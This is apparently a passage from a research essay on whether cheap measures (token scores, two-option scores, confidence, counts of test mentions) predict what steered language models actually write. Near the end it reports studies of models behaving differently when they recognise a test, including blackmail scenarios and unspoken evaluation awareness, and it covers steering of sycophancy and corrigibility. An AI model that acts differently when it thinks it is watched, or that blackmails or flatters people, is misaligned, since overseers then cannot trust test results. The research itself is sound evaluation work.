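| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 0.00% | 2,975 of 2,988 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% | −0.06% | 1,988 of 2,010 |

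The counts of zeros cover both interventions and two control directions for each. Even the largest next-token effect was only 0.28% of the effect of a real change of cue, so it's not surprising that the top two tokens rarely switched order anywhere in the explanation.

Eftekharizadeh's protocol named the written measure as the primary outcome. The problem with that measure was discovered later, but before anyone had looked at the final test results. Eftekharizadeh kept it as the primary outcome, reasoning that what happened to the measure is part of the record, but based all the statistical conclusions on the next-token measure. The paper therefore has a primary outcome that supports no conclusion. This is awkward, but making the next-token measure primary would have hidden the fact that the planned test couldn't detect effects this small.

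### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The 0.28% effect in Llama-3.2-3B was small but statistically clear, with a confidence interval from 0.22% to 0.35%. Eftekharizadeh compared it with two controls. One, a random direction drawn to match the way activations normally vary, had a smaller effect of the opposite sign, so by this comparison the result looked specific to the cue.

For the other control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels separately for each question used in the fitting, then fitted a direction in the same way. This direction had no information about which option the cue named, yet it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The study's rule required the control's share to be reliably below half. The scrambled direction was still built from activation changes caused by changing a cue, so it probably captured what those changes have in common. Scrambling also altered which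 pairs of options appeared together in the fitting, so it isn't a perfect control.

Edit size matters in these comparisons because directions of equal length can remove very different amounts of an activation. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the scrambled direction removed about as much as erasing the real one, so a larger edit doesn't explain its effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, the replacement intervention did pass the study's test, but it changed the activation about three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random one. Eftekharizadeh noted that this larger edit could explain the pass.

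An earlier patching experiment in the same study produced a large but misleading score. Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation moved the next-token measure by 0.194, but copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by almost as much, 0.189. Since the effect barely depended on the cue, it can't be evidence that the cue's content was carried over. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to activations copied into the wrong positions. With the positions aligned, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, indistinguishable from zero.

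Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these interventions failed to establish that the explanations use the cue. The explanations may still use it, since the cue could act through other layers, through several positions at once, or in a nonlinear form.

### Unchanged text and changed text

In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the cue direction measurably shifted the next-token distribution, but about 99% of the effects on the written text were exactly zero. The shift shows that the intervention did something despite the zeros, but it isn't evidence that a reader would see a different explanation.

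When the text changes, the cause may have nothing to do with the variable under study. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the cue direction had a nonzero written effect on 12 of 194 questions. In three repetitions with new control directions, erasing the scrambled directions had a nonzero effect on 11, 14 and 7 questions, and erasing the random ones on 14, 13 and 21. Wu and Xu found that text can differ even without an intervention. Running a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the top first token on 5 of 500 questions. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic also changed some first tokens. In all but one of the 16-bit setups they tested, these changes occurred only among the 39 questions where the top token led by less than 0.25 logits. Steered and unsteered runs therefore need the same software, number format and batch size.

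A shift at the first token sometimes carries over into the rest of the answer. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Llama model that tends to answer math problems directly, starting with a number or a dollar sign. Steering made such first tokens less likely, and the model wrote out its reasoning instead. When the researchers steered a single feature, most of the effect disappeared if they waited until after the first token. Here the first token decides between two kinds of answer, which is not true of the first word after "Because".

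Researchers can also count the positions where an intervention changes which token the model chooses. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), which adjusts logits directly to change a text's reading level, separates boosts that move a new token into first place from boosts to tokens that already ranked first. Under greedy decoding, only the first kind can change the text. This count takes little extra computation and shows whether a large average shift in the logits went mostly to tokens the model would have written anyway.

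### Sampling more answers

Sampling removes the hard threshold, because any change in a token's probability changes how often the model writes it. But small changes take many answers to detect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% with 80% power takes about 39,000 answers per condition. Effects as small as Eftekharizadeh's are impractical to detect this way. If a real change of cue altered some feature of the explanations by 20 percentage points, 0.28% of that would be 0.056 points, and detecting it could take over 12 million explanations per condition.

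Using the same random numbers in both runs can reduce the number of samples needed. One way to sample a token is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with two tokens, A and B, at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the model sampled A, and an intervention then raises A's probability to 0.7, the same random numbers are guaranteed to produce A again. With only two possible tokens, a rise from 50% to 51% would change the choice in 1% of pairs of runs, always toward the token whose probability rose, and about 800 pairs would be enough to detect it.

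*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared random numbers to compare different models. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to recover random numbers that could have produced an existing text, so that researchers can reuse them under an intervention. The advantage of sharing random numbers shrinks in longer answers, because once one token differs, the same numbers apply to different contexts. If the model's users get greedy answers, sampling also measures something other than the behavior they see.

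Sampling more answers doesn't help if the intervention is unsuitable. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited models' written reasoning in scenarios where they might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences written by hand or taken from other models had little effect on how often the models did either. Replacement sentences sampled from the model itself had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behavior. A researcher who tried only handwritten sentences would have underestimated how much the reasoning matters, however many answers they sampled. Those edits were to text, but an activation copied from a very different run might also have little effect for a similar reason.

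### Generating longer answers

Longer answers give an intervention more chances to change a token, and they reveal effects that appear late. Eftekharizadeh lost some information to the 48-token limit. A check of all 8,464 explanations found eight mentions of the cue that the automatic detector had missed, and in seven of them the text ended just before the word that would have triggered the detector.

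Longer explanations take more computing time, and they accumulate irrelevant changes as well as relevant ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the cue direction changed about 6% of the 48-token explanations. At the same rate per token, erasing it would change about half of all 500-token explanations, and so would erasing the control directions. A change in the text would then mean very little, and someone would have to judge whether the content changed in the relevant way.

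### Intervening more strongly

A strong enough intervention will change the text. Eftekharizadeh confirmed this once with a deliberately large edit, to check that the intervention was working, but did not increase the strength in the experiment itself, because raising it until the text changed would have amounted to searching for a result.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows mathematically that as the steering coefficient grows, the probability of the target tokens can rise and then fall while the distribution collapses onto a few tokens. The usable range of coefficients depends on where researchers add the steering vector. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the maximum coefficient for a Gemma model was 50 when they added the vector only at the last prompt token, but 3 when they added it at every token. A coefficient of 10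 could therefore be mild in one experiment and destructive in another.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much stronger steering changes a model's answers. They inserted an error into the model's written reasoning and had the model continue. Sometimes it followed the error to a wrong answer, and sometimes it ignored or corrected the error. A simple classifier could predict from the activations which would happen, so they steered along the direction the classifier used. At each of eleven steering strengths, 88% to 97% of the continuations that followed the error still ended in a wrong answer. Steering along random directions gave similar results.

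In these experiments, the three kinds of continuation had error rates of about 0%, 0% and 94% regardless of steering. An early summary pooled them, so its overall error rate ranged from 5% to 30% depending on the mix, which seemed to show an effect of steering.

At the strongest setting, steering along eight directions at once stopped 14 of 57 continuations (25%) from following the error, compared with at most 5% for any single direction. Eight directions chosen another way had less effect, so the size of the edit probably doesn't fully explain the result. But 25% is probably an overestimate, because it was the best result from 66 combinations of directions and strengths, and its confidence interval ran from 15% to 37%.

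Testing the chosen setting on new prompts guards against this. In Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh found that erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.18% on the questions reserved for design choices, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the estimate was −0.06%, and the interval included zero.

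## From answer options to free-form answers

An intervention can change a model's text differently than a token score predicts. The best evidence comes from steering. Researchers often score a steering vector by putting two answers in the prompt and checking which one the model favors, but they usually want to know what the model writes when the prompt has no answer options.

### The two-option score

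Many of these experiments use contrastive activation addition (CAA). This method uses questions that list two answers, A and B, one showing the target behavior and the other its opposite. Researchers run each question once with each answer appended, record the activations at the answer, and compute the difference between the average activations for the two behaviors.

To score the vector, they stop the prompt just before the answer and read off two logits, $z^+$ for the letter of the answer that matches the behavior and $z^-$ for the other letter. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, combines them into

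$$\pi = \frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+}+e^{z^-}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z^+-z^-)}}$$

and averages $\pi$ over all the questions. The effect of steering is the change in this average.

The score is just the logit difference on a scale from 0 to 1, so it has the same limitations. It leaves out every other token, and it doesn't show whether steering raised the matching answer's logit or only lowered the opposing one's.

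Researchers disagree on how standard this score is. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes steering evaluations as mostly multiple-choice, while *Don't Lose Focus*, which appeared three months later, says the standard setting is free-form answers judged by a language model.

For the option score to predict free-form answers, several things have to be true:

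- When the model writes its answer, it picks the option whose letter it scored higher.
- The vector pushes the model toward the meaning of an answer, not toward its letter.
- A vector that makes the model prefer a statement someone else wrote also makes it produce such statements itself.
- The effect lasts for the whole answer, and steering doesn't damage the text along the way.

The answer format already matters when researchers build the vector. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so it's obvious where to take the activations. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that a free-form answer has no such token, and considers taking the activations just before the answer begins, taking them at its last token, or averaging them over the whole answer.

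### First tokens that disagree with the answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether models write the option they score highest. They gave six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. For every question, they used a trained classifier to identify the option the model chose in its written answer, then compared it with the option letter that had the highest first-token probability.

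The first token and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time in the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and 13.3% of the time in the largest, with 70 billion. Refusals explain part of this, because the smallest model declined to answer about half the questions and a refusal can't match a letter. But the two also disagreed on MMLU, a set of exam questions, at rates of 51.4%, 35.3% and 13.2% for the three Llama 2 models. The smallest model got 41.0% of the exam questions right judging by its written answers, but only 34.9% judging by its first tokens.

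The first-token score was also easier to distort. One prompt illustrated the format with an example ending in "Answer: C". With that prompt, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under an instruction that gave no example. Its written answers stayed more evenly spread across the options.

One remedy is to read the score where the letter actually appears. The same group tried this in a follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). A Gemma model usually began with "Answer:", so they took its score from the third token. This score was slightly more robust than the first-token score, but less robust than the written answer. Across the four models they tested, the first-token choice disagreed with the written answer 10.2% to 56.8% of the time. When they shuffled the options, the written answers varied less than the first-token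 choices in the three models with high disagreement. There was no difference in the fourth, a Mistral model that usually started with the letter.

None of these models was steered, so the disagreement is in the level of the score, not in the effect of an intervention. A score that is always ten points too low would still measure a five-point change correctly. The models are also old and mostly small, and disagreement fell with size, so current models that follow the requested format may do much better. But a low rate of disagreement shows only that the letter matches the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, not what the model writes without the options.

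### A warning from a single prompt

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) tested the same intervention with and without answer options. They steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model toward corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people correct or change it, while a system prompt told it never to allow this. They asked it to authorize a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose to authorize the change when the prompt listed two options, but when it had no options to choose from, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization, even though the user was asking it to give that authorization.

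This example has only one prompt and one sampled answer per format, though criticism of multiple-choice scores often starts from it. It also has no unsteered answer for comparison, so the vector might have made the free-form answer somewhat more corrigible, but not corrigible enough.

A single answer can be misleading, as an example from Pres and colleagues shows. They steered a model toward myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The steered model wrote that it would wait. But at the decisive word, "latter" (wait) and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so sampling again could easily have produced the opposite answer. None of the unsteered model's top ten words was shortsighted.

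They also ran a broader test on 50 open-ended prompts per behavior. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that matched the behavior and one that opposed it. They then measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each continuation, on a rescaled axis. The changes below are for the quarter of continuations on which the unsteered model's preference for the behavior was weakest.

| Vector | Matching text | Opposing text |
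|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (a different steering method) | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Myopia | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Sycophancy | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The corrigibility and myopia vectors made both the wanted text and the opposing text less likely, but they reduced the likelihood of the opposing text more. A relative score would count this as success, even though the wanted text became less likely. This test gives better evidence than the single prompt, but it measures the likelihood of text that GPT-4 wrote, so it is still a surrogate for what the steered model would write.

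### Raj's frozen interventions

Raj's experiment is more systematic. It covers seven behaviors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj built the vectors from one set of questions and chose the layer and coefficient on another. The coefficient had to keep losses on three capability tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj fixed all the settings before scoring a final set of questions, so the coefficient could not be chosen because it happened to score best on that set.

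This produced 109 different interventions, which moved the option score in the intended direction by an average of 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the final questions. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the gains depended on the vector's direction and not just its length.

Raj then tested three of the behaviors on free-form answers: sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), refusal, and hallucination (making up facts or accepting false premises). Each model answered each behavior's 24 prompts three times, once with steering against the behavior, once without steering, and once with steering toward it. A language model judge then scored how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 4, without being given the steering condition.

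| Behavior | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as the option score predicted. Steering against sycophancy had about twice the effect of steering toward it, and the effects were larger on questions about language-processing research than on political questions.

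Refusal fell when Raj steered against it but didn't rise when Raj steered toward it. The scale may partly explain this. If a model already refuses some prompts outright and the others are too harmless to refuse, steering toward refusal can't raise the score much, even if the average is well below 4. An option score doesn't have this limit because it can rise gradually on every question.

Hallucination is the most serious failure, because steering against it was supposed to make the answers more accurate, and there was no sign of that improvement. The rise of 0.22 points is small, and each behavior had only about 90 sets of answers, so we can't conclude that both directions make models hallucinate more.

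Raj also tried the hallucination vectors on 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a separate dataset, and the option score moved as intended in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. Because the effect carried over to new questions in the same format, new questions alone don't explain why it didn't carry over to free-form answers.

One possible explanation is that steering damaged the models in a way that the capability limits missed. All three protected tests compare scores for prewritten answers. When the models had to write out solutions to math word problems, their accuracy fell by an average of 10 percentage points, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. A model that reasons slightly worse might make up more facts whichever way it is steered. This would be a direct path, like the damaged text in the earlier refusal example, but nobody has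 tested whether it explains the result.

The averages also leave out some of the worst answers. Raj removed 12 of the 288 sets of three answers because they contained an answer that was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1. Seven of them came from steering against refusal, and these made up almost a third of that model's prompts in this condition. The remaining 276 sets cover only prompts on which the model could still finish its answers under steering, which is a selection problem like the one in the lorcainide trial.

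### What a correlation of 0.945 measures

Raj reports a rank correlation of 0.945 between the gains on the selection questions and the gains on the final questions. It would be easy to read this as strong evidence that the option score is a good surrogate. But both gains are changes in the same option score, measured on different questions. If $\Delta S$ is an intervention's effect on the option score and $\Delta T$ its effect on free-form answers, Raj's number is

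$$\mathrm{corr}(\Delta S_{\text{selection}},\ \Delta S_{\text{final}})$$

whereas across-intervention surrogacy requires a high value of

$$\mathrm{corr}(\Delta S,\ \Delta T)$$

The first correlation shows that the option score is repeatable. A researcher who finds a large gain on some questions can expect a similar gain on others like them, which is useful because repeatability can't be assumed with steering. The correlation is calculated without $\Delta T$, so it provides no evidence about $\Delta T$.

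Repeatability corresponds roughly to $\kappa_S$ in Schultzberg's formula, the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from real differences between interventions. The ordinary correlation in Raj's data was 0.969, so $\kappa_S$ is probably close to 1. Noise in the option score would therefore hardly hide any relationship with free-form answers. But a precise score can still be a poor predictor, as Schultzberg's headline ratings were.

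Raj's design could provide an estimate of surrogacy, meaning how well a change in the option score predicts a change in the judge's score. Four models, three behaviors and two directions give up to 24 interventions, each with a change in both scores. Plotting these pairs would test surrogacy directly, although the changes in the judge's score would be noisy because each point would be based on at most 24 prompts.

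### Does the vector follow the meaning or the letter?

A steering vector built from lettered answers might partly encode the letters. Suppose A always means taboo, B normal and C expected in the questions used to build the vector, and researchers want to steer from taboo toward expected. If steering makes C more likely relative to A, the vector may have shifted the model's assessment of the behavior toward expected, or it may only have raised the probability of the letter C.

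In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the letters. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector tied to the meaning should raise A, while one tied to the letter should still raise C. They tried all five possible reassignments in four models, using questions about social norms. In a typical pair of questions, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

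With the original letters, steering shifted the log-likelihood difference between the two answers by 4.63. After reassignment, the shift toward the original letters was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift toward the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. In two of the five cases, the vector pushed the model away from the intended meaning, and in another it barely moved the model toward or away from that meaning.

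Changing the order of the options showed that the vector corresponded more to the letter than to its position in the list. Gao and colleagues identified the directions that most directly change the letters' logits. The part of the vector along those directions made up 15% of its squared length but produced 96% of its effect on the original letters.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. In a more detailed version of the test, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter. On another dataset, which asks whether actions are bad, ok or good, the models on average followed the meaning more in all five reassignments. This may be because Gao and colleagues mostly used earlier layers for that dataset, since on the social-norm questions the preference for letters appeared only in later layers. Raj's vectors for three of the four models were in the first half of the network or near the middle, so they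 may be less prone to this problem.

Gao and colleagues also found a fairly simple way to reduce it, which was to build a vector under each of the six possible assignments of letters and average them. With the original letters, the averaged vector had a much smaller effect than the usual one (1.26 compared with 4.62). But when the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the averaged vector had a larger effect (3.91 compared with 2.85). Researchers who tested only the original letters would have chosen the usual vector, which was worse at promoting the meaning.

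Even a vector that promotes an answer's meaning rather than its letter may not affect free-form answers. Gao and colleagues took published CAA vectors for two Llama 2 models and swapped the letters A and B. For hallucination and refusal, the effect after the swap was 0.94 to 1.10 times the original, so these vectors weren't just promoting a letter. The researchers then had the models write free-form answers, which three language model judges scored from 0 to 10. They checked the judges against human ratings.

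| Behavior and model | Effect on option score | Effect on free-form answers | 95% interval for free-form effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 | 1.66 to 3.82 |
| Hallucination, 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 | −0.65 to 1.24 |
| Refusal, 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 | −0.16 to 0.44 |
| Refusal, 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 | −0.96 to 0.04 |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 | −0.04 to 1.13 |
| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 | 1.00 to 2.55 |

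The two refusal vectors had large effects on the option score and no clear effect on the written answers. The sycophancy vector for the smaller model clearly made the written answers more sycophantic, but it lowered the option score only slightly, and not reliably.

The correlation between the two effects over the six rows is about −0.04. This is a crude measure of across-intervention surrogacy, which Raj's correlation doesn't measure. With only six points, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.8, so the result can't establish much. The rows also mix three behaviors with separate scoring rules, and the two formats used different steering strengths. Still, anyone who had used the option score to choose among these vectors would have wrongly picked refusal over sycophancy.

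### Why Im and Li found agreement

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that findings from multiple choice generalize to open-ended text. They compared four ways of computing a steering vector on seven behaviors in a Llama 2 chat model. On multiple-choice questions, the average difference used in CAA did best on all seven behaviors. On free-form answers, which GPT-4 scored, it did best on four and came second on the other three, behind a vector taken from a trained classifier.

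This claim is about methods, and the evidence for it is reasonable. Of the four methods, the two based on principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) did poorly in both formats. A researcher who chose a method by its option scores would have avoided these two and chosen a good method overall.

Im and Li don't test whether a particular vector's option score predicts how much that same vector changes free-form text, because they built new vectors for the free-form experiment. For these, they appended full answers to the questions instead of letters and took the activations at the end. They also tuned the coefficient for multiple choice but used +1 and −1 for free-form answers. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors taken from the prompt alone, from the prompt with an answer, and from an answer alone. Two vectors computed with the same formula can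 therefore be quite different interventions if their activations come from different sources.

Their results do show how poorly the effect sizes match. Each gap below is the difference between steering toward a behavior and steering against it, using the average-difference method.

| Behavior | Gap in option score (percentage points) | Gap in free-form score (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64 | 0.4 |
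| Corrigibility | 61 | 2.3 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 55 | 0.2 |
| Self-awareness as an AI | 50 | 0.8 |
| Survival instinct | 40 | 0.9 |
| Wealth seeking | 36 | 0.4 |
| One-box choice in a decision puzzle | 33 | 2.7 |

The behavior with the smallest gap on multiple choice has the largest gap in free-form answers. The ranking of methods can also reverse. For corrigibility, the classifier's vector had a smaller gap on multiple choice than the average-difference vector (42 points compared with 61) but a free-form gap more than three times as large (7.6 compared with 2.3).

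The refusal result again looks like a measurement problem. With the average-difference vector, free-form answers scored 10 when steered toward refusal and 9.6 when steered against it. Im and Li don't report a score for unsteered answers, but the two weak methods scored about 4.5 in both directions, which is probably near the unsteered level. If so, steering with this vector greatly raised the refusal score in both directions. The judge gives high scores for not answering the question, so damaged or evasive text might also score high. The gap could then be only 0.4 because both scores were near the top of the scale, not because steering had no effect on the text.

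So the results of these studies conflict less than their conclusions do. Im and Li's weak methods were weak in both formats, which is enough to make the overall rankings similar. The concepts near zero on both measures had the same effect in Billa's study. Among vectors that clearly change the option score, the size of that change has so far been a poor predictor of how much the text changes, and for hallucination even the direction was unreliable. I expect option scores to be fairly good for finding a promising method but bad for predicting what a chosen vector will do. They can also miss vectors that work, as in Gao and colleagues' sycophancy result.

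The results for sycophancy are harder to reconcile. Sycophancy was the behavior on which the two formats agreed in Raj's experiment, but in Gao and colleagues' experiment the text changed and the option scores did not. Raj chose the layer and coefficient separately for each model, while Gao and colleagues reused published vectors at fixed strengths, and the models and questions only partly overlap. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so it is too early to conclude that option scores work for sycophancy and fail for refusal.

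### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. An option score taken directly after the question skips this step, so it measures how the model would answer without written reasoning.

Reasoning can make the final answer harder to change by putting one answer far ahead. A shift of 1.25 logits that raises $\pi$ from 30% to 60% in an immediate answer raises it from 0.03% to only 0.12% if reasoning has first put the opposite answer 8 logits ahead. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that steering one reasoning model changed its final answer much less often when they reused its unsteered reasoning than when it wrote new reasoning under steering.

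But reasoning doesn't always counteract an intervention. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines models steered toward a wrong answer and finds that their reasoning sometimes contains made-up support for that answer or reaches a conclusion that doesn't follow. Such reasoning may make the wrong answer more convincing to a reader. Stronger steering also increased hallucination in the reasoning, so some of the change in answers may come from damage to the model's reasoning.

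Some models do part of their reasoning in activations instead of words. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that information about the task was still readable in those activations, but steering them had little effect on the text the model wrote afterwards. The effect weakened when the model switched to writing. A score taken from the activations before the switch would have made the intervention look much more successful.

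For a model that reasons, the same vector can affect the answer differently depending on whether researchers steer during the reasoning, steer only after it, or leave the reasoning out. An option score measures the effect without reasoning, but people often use the model with reasoning.

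## Confidence and evaluation awareness as steps on the way to behavior

Option scores are popular surrogates because they are cheap. Researchers choose other surrogates because they think the surrogate causes the behavior. A model may abstain because it has little confidence in its answer, or behave well because it recognizes that someone is testing it. If so, measuring the internal state should reveal something about the behavior. But this reasoning combines three claims:

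- The state predicts the behavior. Researchers can check this without intervening.
- Changing the state changes the behavior. Checking this takes an intervention.
- The intervention changes the behavior only through that state, with no direct path around it. To check this, researchers also need a way to hold the state fixed.

Experiments often support prediction or control. Evidence against a direct path, which the Prentice criterion also requires, is much rarer.

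### Steering Gemma's confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether confidence determines when a model abstains. The researchers used factual questions with four numbered options, and in some runs the model could also choose 5 to abstain. Their main measure of confidence was the next-token probability of an option, rescaled to better match how often the model is right.

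The evidence that confidence predicts abstention comes mainly from GPT-4o. The researchers measured its confidence with no option to abstain, then asked the same questions with that option. When confidence was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

To test whether confidence controls abstention, they steered Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. Their steering vector was the difference in average activations between 25 questions on which the model's best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 on which it was only slightly more probable. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector couldn't just reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. They then steered in both directions on 500 other questions. The last two rows of the table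 below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Strongest steering toward low confidence | Strongest steering toward high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 33.5% | 93% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 13.7 | 43.1 |

Steering had a very large effect on abstention, but the extra answers were wrong about half the time. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points, whereas someone using confidence as a surrogate for correctness would have expected it to rise, because higher confidence goes with higher accuracy in unsteered runs. Answering questions Gemma would otherwise have skipped could explain the drop, so it doesn't show that steering damaged the model's knowledge.

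Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm wrong answers do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two settings are about equally good, with a net gain equivalent to 6 or 7 right answers per 100 questions. If a wrong answer does twice that much harm, both settings do more harm than good, and the net harm is almost five times as large in the high-confidence setting.

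### A mediator that almost contains the outcome

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which splits an intervention's effect into the parts that pass through measured intermediate variables (mediators) and the part that doesn't. One mediator was the confidence shift, the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The other was the policy shift, the change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given probability of the best answer.

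| Route from steering to abstention | Effect on the log-odds of abstaining | Share of the total effect (−0.82) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Policy shift | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither mediator | −0.32 | 39% |

The shares add up to about 132%. The paper warns that effects on this scale don't sum to the total, but also says the two mediators together account for 93.3%. Subtracting the direct effect from the total, another common method, gives 61%. As with the proportion explained, the percentage depends heavily on the method used.

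A more basic problem is that the confidence shift almost contains the outcome. Let $C_1$ to $C_4$ be the probabilities of the four answers and $C_5$ the probability of abstaining. Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains when

$$\max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_5 < 0$$

The confidence shift is the change in the left-hand side. If researchers also know the unsteered value of the left-hand side, they can work out whether the model abstains. Explaining abstention by the confidence shift is therefore a bit like explaining an election result by the change in the winner's margin, because the effect must pass through this quantity whether the vector represents confidence or merely a tendency to choose 5.

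The policy shift is more informative because it shows that the best answer's probability alone fails the Prentice criterion here. If steering affected abstention only through that probability, the abstention rate at a given probability would be the same with and without steering, but it differed slightly.

A better test would take the vector from runs with no option to abstain, then check whether it changes abstention when that option is available. The researchers took it from runs with the option because steering vectors tend to work best in the context they come from. That makes sense for controlling abstention, but it makes confidence harder to distinguish from a preference for 5.

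Instructions can also change how often a model abstains without changing its confidence, so measuring only confidence would miss differences in abstention. In another part of the study, the researchers told models to abstain below a stated confidence threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the confidence measured earlier still helped predict which questions it skipped. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that worked best.

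### Stated confidence follows commitment

The gap between abstention and correctness is even larger for stated confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence without telling them that a decision would follow. The models then saw each answer again and either committed to it, which meant showing it to an imaginary user, or replaced it with "I don't know".

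Kumaran measured how well confidence separated committed answers from withdrawn ones and how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. In eight combinations of model and question set, ratings on a ten-label scale had a higher AUC for commitment than for correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26, with a median difference of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02. The ratings were worse than token probabilities at identifying correct answers, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.65 compared with 0.62 to 0.80.

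Stated confidence could predict commitment better than it predicts correctness even if it were only an estimate of correctness. Similarly, a forecaster's stated chance of rain might predict whether the forecaster takes an umbrella better than it predicts rain, because the forecaster acts on the forecast. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment, but its predictions of correctness were close to chance. If the remainder were just more information about correctness, it should have predicted both.

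Kumaran also found a direction specific to stated confidence in Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. Steering along it changed the later abstention decisions. This is better evidence that something related to confidence influences abstention, because the direction can't have come from a preference for an option the model hadn't yet been given.

But Kumaran doesn't conclude that the rating causes the decision. Both may come from the same internal state. If so, stated confidence would be a good surrogate for commitment when an intervention changes that state, but not when it changes only the wording. It would not be a good surrogate for correctness in either case.

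### Why researchers count mentions of testing

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is spoken if the model mentions it in its reasoning or answer, and unspoken otherwise. Developers run safety tests to learn how a model will behave in ordinary use. If it behaves well only because it recognizes the test, the results won't apply to ordinary use.

Before release, developers can't directly observe ordinary use on a large scale, so instead they often count the times a model mentions being tested. If it rarely does, the test seems realistic. This count can affect what developers publish. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld full results from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said these scenarios were tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behavior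 in them to represent what it would do in real situations.

Counting mentions relies on two assumptions: that fewer mentions mean less recognition, and that less recognition makes behavior more like ordinary use.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a striking exception to the first assumption. The UK AI Security Institute compared two Claude models:

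| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned testing spontaneously | 11.0% | 2.3% |

If we judged awareness by mentions of being tested, we would conclude that the newer model was less aware. Asking the model afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the model may recognize a test only once someone raises the possibility.

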